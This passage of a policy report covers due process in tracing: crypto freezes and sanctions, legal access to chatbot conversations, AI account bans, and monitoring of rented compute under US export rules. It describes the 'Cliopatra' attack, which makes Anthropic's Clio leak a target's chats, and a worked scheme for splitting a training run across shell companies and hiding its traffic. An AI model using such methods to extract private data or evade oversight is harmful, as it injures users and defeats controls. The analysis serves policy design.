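A customer can complain to the exchange, then to a regulator, and finally go to court or arbitration. None of these routes directly reaches the tracing firm, which has no contract with the customer. Americans had a similar problem with credit reports until a 1970 law gave them the right to check and dispute those reports, but it isn't clear that this law covers a risk score attached to an address. Europeans may have more protection. In 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing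 a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. People can then demand safeguards such as human review. The same reasoning seems to apply to a tracing firm's risk score.

### Freezes by issuers and courts

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins in anyone's wallet, even if the holder has never dealt with the issuer. In 2025 Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million at the request of the Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that Tether should have insisted on the formal procedure for foreign requests. Whatever the merits of that case, an innocent holder in this position has to persuade a foreign police force or pay for a lawsuit while the coins stay frozen.

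Courts also freeze accounts when fraud victims ask them to. Bloomberg Government's *To Address Crypto Fraud Effectively, Learn How Blockchain Works* (2026) describes two cases. In *Steinhardt v. albertAI.click*, the plaintiff won an order freezing accounts associated with a list of wallets that turned out to include the plaintiff's own. In *Cohn v. Popescu* (2024), a court froze accounts without evidence tying their owners to the alleged scam, so the owners had to prove their innocence to get their money back.

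Lawyers who advise technology and finance companies wrote the article, and exchanges have good reason to dislike such orders. But the article identifies a real weakness in tracing. Scammers often send victims small "profits" to win their trust, and that money may come from other victims. When it does, a correct trace will end at the account of another victim.

These mistakes often go unnoticed because nobody challenges the tracing. The account owners may not hear of the case until after the freeze. One proposal is to have an independent expert check the trace before any freeze. Federal judges can also require a plaintiff to put up money to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms, which would discourage careless lists of accounts if the sum were large enough.

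### Tornado Cash and the mixer rule

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash, saying it had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Americans could no longer lawfully use it, even just to hide their salaries from strangers.

Almost immediately, somebody sent 0.1 ether from the mixer to each of hundreds of addresses, many belonging to celebrities. On Ethereum a person can't refuse an ordinary payment. The website of Aave, a lending service that screened visitors with TRM Labs' data, then blocked some of the recipients until its developers fixed the problem. The tracing was correct that these people had received money from a sanctioned service, but it was a mistake to treat that as evidence of something they had done. The Treasury said that its reporting rules technically applied to the unwanted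 payments, but that it wouldn't prioritise enforcement against people who reported them late.

Six users of the mixer Tornado Cash, backed by Coinbase, sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, but the judges found that the mixer's unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The court did not rule that people have a right to use mixers. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, but a tracing firm can still label withdrawals from it as risky, and an exchange can still refuse them.

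The Treasury had also tried a broader approach. In October 2023 its financial crime bureau, FinCEN, proposed that banks and exchanges report transactions they suspected of involving mixing outside the United States. The proposal defined mixing to include splitting up payments and using an address only once, as Nakamoto had advised every Bitcoin user to do. Investigators would therefore have received many reports about people taking ordinary precautions.

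FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on October 5, citing public comments and the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. It also dropped a 2020 plan to require extra records and reports on certain payments involving wallets that people control themselves. In November it abandoned a plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

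Scrapping the mixer rule has a downside for investigators, because the rule was meant to help fight ransomware (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). Exchanges must still report transactions that look suspicious, but each exchange decides for itself whether a mixer withdrawal looks suspicious.

### What a conversation reveals

A payment record may show that someone paid a clinic, but a conversation with a chatbot may include the symptoms, the diagnosis and what the person hasn't told their family. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) notes that AI models have replaced search engines for many people, and that some users become very attached to them as companions. People also type things they would never act on. A provider looking for criminals will therefore read a lot of private thoughts, mostly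 those of innocent users, who vastly outnumber the guilty.

American courts haven't settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects conversations with AI systems. The best argument that it does comes from *Chatrie*, where the justices compared a phone's location history with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Chats resemble emails far more than they resemble bank deposit slips. EFF, a digital rights group, considers this part of the decision especially important.

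The argument for protecting chatbot messages seems stronger than the argument against it, because a user who asks a chatbot about an illness isn't choosing to tell the company's staff. But a prosecutor could argue that the company is the recipient of the message, because its model reads and answers it. In explaining why emails deserve more protection than Coinbase's files, the First Circuit noted that an email company merely carries messages between other people, while Coinbase generated its records in the course of its own business. Pennsylvania's supreme court has also held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, though Fallon notes that this ruling came before *Chatrie*.

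Police often avoid the question, sometimes by taking the chats from a suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism suspect who gave officers the passcode to a phone containing incriminating ChatGPT conversations. When police ask the provider instead, they appear to follow the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant depending on the kind of data. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before disclosing what a user wrote.

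Private litigants can also obtain conversations. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in January 2026 to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, an order that the online guide *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* also describes. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but users often describe themselves in the text. In 2025 the same court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. A lawsuit can thus override users' choices and the company's retention limits even when the users are not parties to it.

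### Searching everyone's chats for one suspect

A reverse warrant requires a company to search its users for anyone who matches a clue. Investigators used one on ChatGPT in 2025 while pursuing a suspect in a child exploitation case whom they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about two prompts he had given ChatGPT, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Prosecutors got a warrant requiring OpenAI to find the user who had asked this on about April 18 and supply the user's name, IP addresses and login history for the month.

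This search was narrow because the investigators had the exact prompt, ChatGPT's reply and an approximate date, and many innocent people were unlikely to match all three. A warrant for everyone who had asked how to remove blood from a carpet would be much broader. Stanford CIS (2025) argues that reverse warrants are inherently overbroad because they demand information on everyone who fits a description, when a warrant should start with a suspect.

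Such requests can multiply quickly. Google received its first warrant for phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. To limit the intrusion, it worked out a three-step procedure with the police. In *Chatrie*, Google first supplied anonymous locations for phones within 150 metres of the bank over an hour. It then supplied two hours of movements, including outside that area, for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names.

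Someone could probably have identified the phones' owners despite the anonymity, because the second batch of data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The Fifth Circuit had ruled in 2024 that warrants of this kind are unconstitutional. In July 2025, Google moved location histories onto users' own phones, after which it said it could no longer answer such warrants. AI providers could do the same with conversations, as OpenAI plans for some business customers.

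### Mistaken bans

A well-documented case of wrongful automated flagging began in 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but the investigator had trouble telling him because he had lost his email and phone number along with the account. Google still refused to restore it.

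AI bans can go wrong in similar ways, although the user usually loses less. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent software OpenClaw, for "suspicious" activity. It restored his account a few hours later, after his post about the ban had spread widely. Most users can't attract that much attention, so they have to rely on the appeal form.

Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. That figure isn't an error rate for all its bans. OpenAI also accepts appeals, but each company reviews appeals against its own bans and may give the user only a general reason. A business that has built its product on one company's model could lose several days' work while it waits for a decision.

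### Looking for patterns without reading chats

Providers can reduce the need for staff to read conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and gives staff a description of each remaining group. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, whose conversations looked harmless individually.

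Somebody had to trace the group back to its accounts to ban the spammers. Clio therefore protects people while the provider looks for patterns, but not once the provider starts investigating a group they fall into.

The protection can also fail earlier. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack in which an outsider submits specially written chats so that Clio groups them with a target's conversation and reveals some of it in the group's description. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographic details and one symptom recovered the medical history 39% of the time, and much more often with other models and more prior knowledge. The attacker has to see Clio's output, which is usually internal, so publishing detailed results is riskier than showing them to a few staff.

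### What a fair procedure would contain

Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) drew up seven requirements for cryptocurrency evidence: lawful processing, authenticity, reliability, qualified analysts, verifiability, a documented chain of evidence and the right to inspect the records. They had criminal cases in mind. Someone who loses an account without a trial also needs to hear about it and have a way to object. A procedure for either kind of company should include the following:

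1. Start from a reported incident where possible, and search only the records and dates it requires.
2. Record the source and date of every tag and every link between accounts, so that staff can find and undo whatever depended on a wrong one.
3. Distinguish people who control an account from people who only received money from it or shared a relay with it.
4. Have a person review the evidence before a lasting freeze, a ban for serious misuse or a report to the police.
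5. Freeze only the amount in dispute, and release it after a fixed period unless a court or the police justify keeping it.
6. Tell the person what they are supposed to have done, in enough detail to answer it, as soon as the law allows.
7. Send appeals to someone who took no part in the decision, with a deadline and the power to correct the underlying tag.
8. Send corrections to every company and agency that received the original finding.
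9. Log every search of users' records, let an outside auditor inspect the log, and publish how many findings turned out wrong.
10. Keep the evidence until the appeal is over, including anything that helps the accused.

Telling people immediately would sometimes warn a thief, so a company could reasonably wait a day or two while stolen money might still move. Once the money is frozen, that reason mostly disappears, and an exchange should need a court or police order to stay silent longer.

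## Tracing the use of computing power

When someone misuses an open-weight model on rented chips, investigators have to rely on the compute provider's records. Each provider keeps its own, and no public ledger links rentals across providers.

### What a compute provider sees

A customer who rents chips opens an account, picks a type of chip and a data centre, and pays by the hour or signs a contract lasting months. The provider keeps the customer's name, payment details and hours of use for billing. It also measures how much electricity the machines draw, and can see how much data enters and leaves them and which IP addresses they connect to.

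Measurements of chip activity and power use give a rough idea of what kind of work a customer is running. Training a large model keeps all the chips busy for weeks, with short dips when they stop together to exchange results or save their progress. Serving a model to the public tends to use more power by day than at night. A customer can hide either pattern by running pointless calculations, and the measurements reveal little about a model's purpose, since training one to find new medicines looks much like training one to find weaknesses in software.

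Compute providers don't normally look at their customers' code or data. Customers keep trade secrets and medical records on the rented machines, and few would rent them if the provider's staff could browse freely. Some newer chips also encrypt data while they work on it, so the staff couldn't read it. A compute provider's records therefore contain an account, an amount and a time but none of the suspect's words, which makes them more like a blockchain than like an AI provider's logs.

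### Cloud companies and exchanges

Most computing power, like most cryptocurrency, passes through a few big companies that can check who their customers are. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 60% of the cloud market in 2025. Anyone who wants to rent 10,000 chips for three months has only a few providers to choose from, and each can ask who owns the customer's business.

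Investigators can follow stolen coins to an exchange, but no similar trail leads from a phishing email to the chips that generated it. They would have to ask every compute provider, and no provider would know what to search for.

Payment is a partial exception. Some marketplaces that rent out spare chips accept cryptocurrency, so if police already suspect a particular rental, a tracing firm may be able to follow the payment back to an exchange that knows who the payer is.

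### The November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

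BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this business. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese-owned companies, or to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. With cooling, that many H100s would draw roughly a megawatt.

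| Who | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chip exporters | Check who owns or controls the buyer and whom its data centre will serve |
| Data centres abroad | Check who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and get a licence before serving Chinese-owned companies above the threshold |
| Data centres already above the threshold | Get a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue, "or face future export restrictions" |
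| Exporters to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Get a licence for any advanced chips, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports |

US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by choosing not to ask the customer. The rule works less well when the customer gives a convincing false answer.

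The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This exemption depends on what the customer computes, which a data centre can't learn by checking who owns the customer. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and use half of them to train a language model. To rule this out, the data centre would have to inspect the company's software, which the company would probably resist.

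A different rule covers chips that the United States allows into China itself. Since January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the importer must run know-your-customer checks on its users, including people who rent the chips remotely. BIS therefore relies on companies in China to keep out customers that the US government has barred, and it can't easily check whether they do.

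The November rule seems to have affected the market within days. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that the rental price of one of Nvidia's newer chips had fallen. Falling prices suggest that data centres are turning Chinese customers away or expect to, but they don't show how much access Chinese companies have lost.

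Enforcement may be weak because the agency responsible for it, BIS, may not have wanted the rule. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted the rule to the end.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

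BIS had earlier tried to make American cloud companies check their foreign customers. Its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), responded to hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets, and also implemented part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that each company would have had to set up a customer identification programme, much as banks do.

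i2Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run internet infrastructure, told BIS that its proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value data privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) agreed with the goal but warned that collecting and sharing customer records would create new privacy risks.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as not enacted in March 2025, and BIS doesn't appear to have adopted it since. A data centre in Malaysia therefore has to find out who owns its large customers, while an American cloud company renting out chips at home has no general duty to do so, although it must not serve anyone under sanctions. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

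### Smuggled chips and shell companies

Customer checks don't cover chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Nanos and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is around a million H100s.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The category includes ordinary servers, but the ones that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of an AI server.

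These figures are good evidence that many AI servers reached China through other countries. They don't show how many arrived illegally, because the United States has been willing to license some advanced chips for China since January 2026. They also don't identify who shipped the servers. SemiAnalysis says it has private sources too, but outsiders can't check those.

Shell companies make it harder to find the buyer. A smuggler might register a company in Malaysia, order servers for a data centre there, and send them on to China. Megaspeed was a real business with real data centres, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that some of the chips in its $12 billion of deals with Nvidia may have gone to China. An inspector who visited one working data centre would have learned little about where the rest of the chips were.

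Chips have serial numbers, so investigators who find one in the wrong country can ask the manufacturer for the first buyer's name. To trace it further, they would need sales records from every later owner, who may have kept none.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. One method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server times the reply.

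Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and a message from a server to a chip has to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within about 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up much, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one in Malaysia unless somebody extracts its key and puts it in a computer nearby. A slow answer is less informative, since a bad connection may be the cause.

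Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays. Reuters had also reported that American officials hid tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Neither the demonstration nor the use of tracking devices was a public test against smugglers who know about the system and try to defeat it, so the method's real error rate is unknown.

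A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented through Megaspeed would have correctly reported their location.

### One job across five providers

Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model. It sets up five shell companies, and each rents chips from a different data centre abroad. (The companies and numbers are invented.)

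| Data centre | Customer on the contract | Chips | TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore trading company | 700 | 11.1 million | 92% |
| B | Malaysian software company | 650 | 10.3 million | 86% |
| C | Dubai consultancy | 600 | 9.5 million | 79% |
| D | Thai games studio | 550 | 8.7 million | 73% |
| E | Brazilian start-up | 500 | 7.9 million | 66% |
| Total | | 3,000 | 47.5 million | 396% |

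The job is almost four times the threshold, but no single data centre exceeds it. Even if data centre A found out who owned its customer, it might not need a licence, as long as it served few other Chinese-owned companies.

The rule does add up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. That description clearly fits one operator with several connected buildings. It is less clear whether it fits five competitors whose shared customer connects their machines with its own software. Even if it does, each operator would have to know about the other four.

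Splitting the job makes training less efficient, because chips normally exchange results many times a minute over very fast connections inside one building. But Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that separate groups of chips could train a small language model while communicating 500 times less often, with little or no loss of quality. A company willing to accept some inefficiency could probably do the same with a larger model.

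### What a shared registry would reveal

A registry that listed only rentals above the threshold would contain none of the five. If data centres instead reported every rental of 100 chips or more, with the customer's owner, the number of chips and the dates, the registry would show 3,000 chips under one owner. The company could avoid this by renting fewer than 100 chips from each of 31 providers, but it would need more contracts and shell companies, and training would probably slow down further.

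The company could also pay five unrelated people to pose as the owners, and the registry would then show five customers with no obvious connection. Payments and network traffic might still link them. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes two bytes. If the sites exchanged a full copy every hour for 90 days, each would send 200 gigabytes an hour, at about the same minute as the others. Matching these transfers by size and time would resemble how researchers matched Celsius' customers to Ethereum addresses.

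Some matches would be false, because many companies back up their data on the hour and many rentals start on the first of the month. The company could also hide the bursts by sending data continuously at about 440 megabits a second, which is well within the capacity of an ordinary business connection.

A registry detailed enough to catch this company would also expose many innocent customers. A competitor with access could tell when a company had started training a new model and roughly how big the model was. Records of traffic from universities and hospitals would reveal whom they exchange data with. A government agency with free access would have the names of thousands of people and organizations it had no reason to suspect, much as the IRS did with Coinbase's customers. The registry would also attract thieves, as a pooled log of AI requests would.

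A narrower version could avoid most of this. Each data centre would replace the owner's registration number with a code calculated with a secret key, and a neutral body would add up the chips under each code. It would contact the data centres only when one owner's total passed the threshold. This would catch companies that split their rentals under their own name or through subsidiaries they admit to owning, but not those that hire people to pose as owners. Investigators could seek payment and traffic records for those cases one at a time, with a court order.

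### Large training runs and small crimes

The largest training runs are hard to hide. California's law on the most advanced AI models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching that total in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, drawing around 45 megawatts. Keeping each data centre below the US threshold would mean splitting the chips among 43 data centres.

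Compute records can show who is able to train a large AI model, and often who is probably doing so. They can't show what the computing power is used for, because a cloud company may use just as many chips to answer its customers' questions.

Most misuse of open-weight models takes far too little computing power to notice this way. A server with eight H100s has about 1% of the threshold's computing power and costs a few hundred dollars a day to rent. If it wrote 2,000 words a second, it could produce more than a million 150-word phishing emails a day. A fraudster renting it would look to the provider like any small software company. A smaller model could run on a home computer, with no provider involved.

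Lowering the reporting threshold to eight chips would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses without distinguishing the fraudster from them. Investigators would do better to start with the crime. If a hacking agent attacks a company directly from a rented server, the victim's logs will contain the server's IP address, and the provider can look up who was renting it at the time. That gives the police a name to check, unless the hacker used a VPN or a stolen account.
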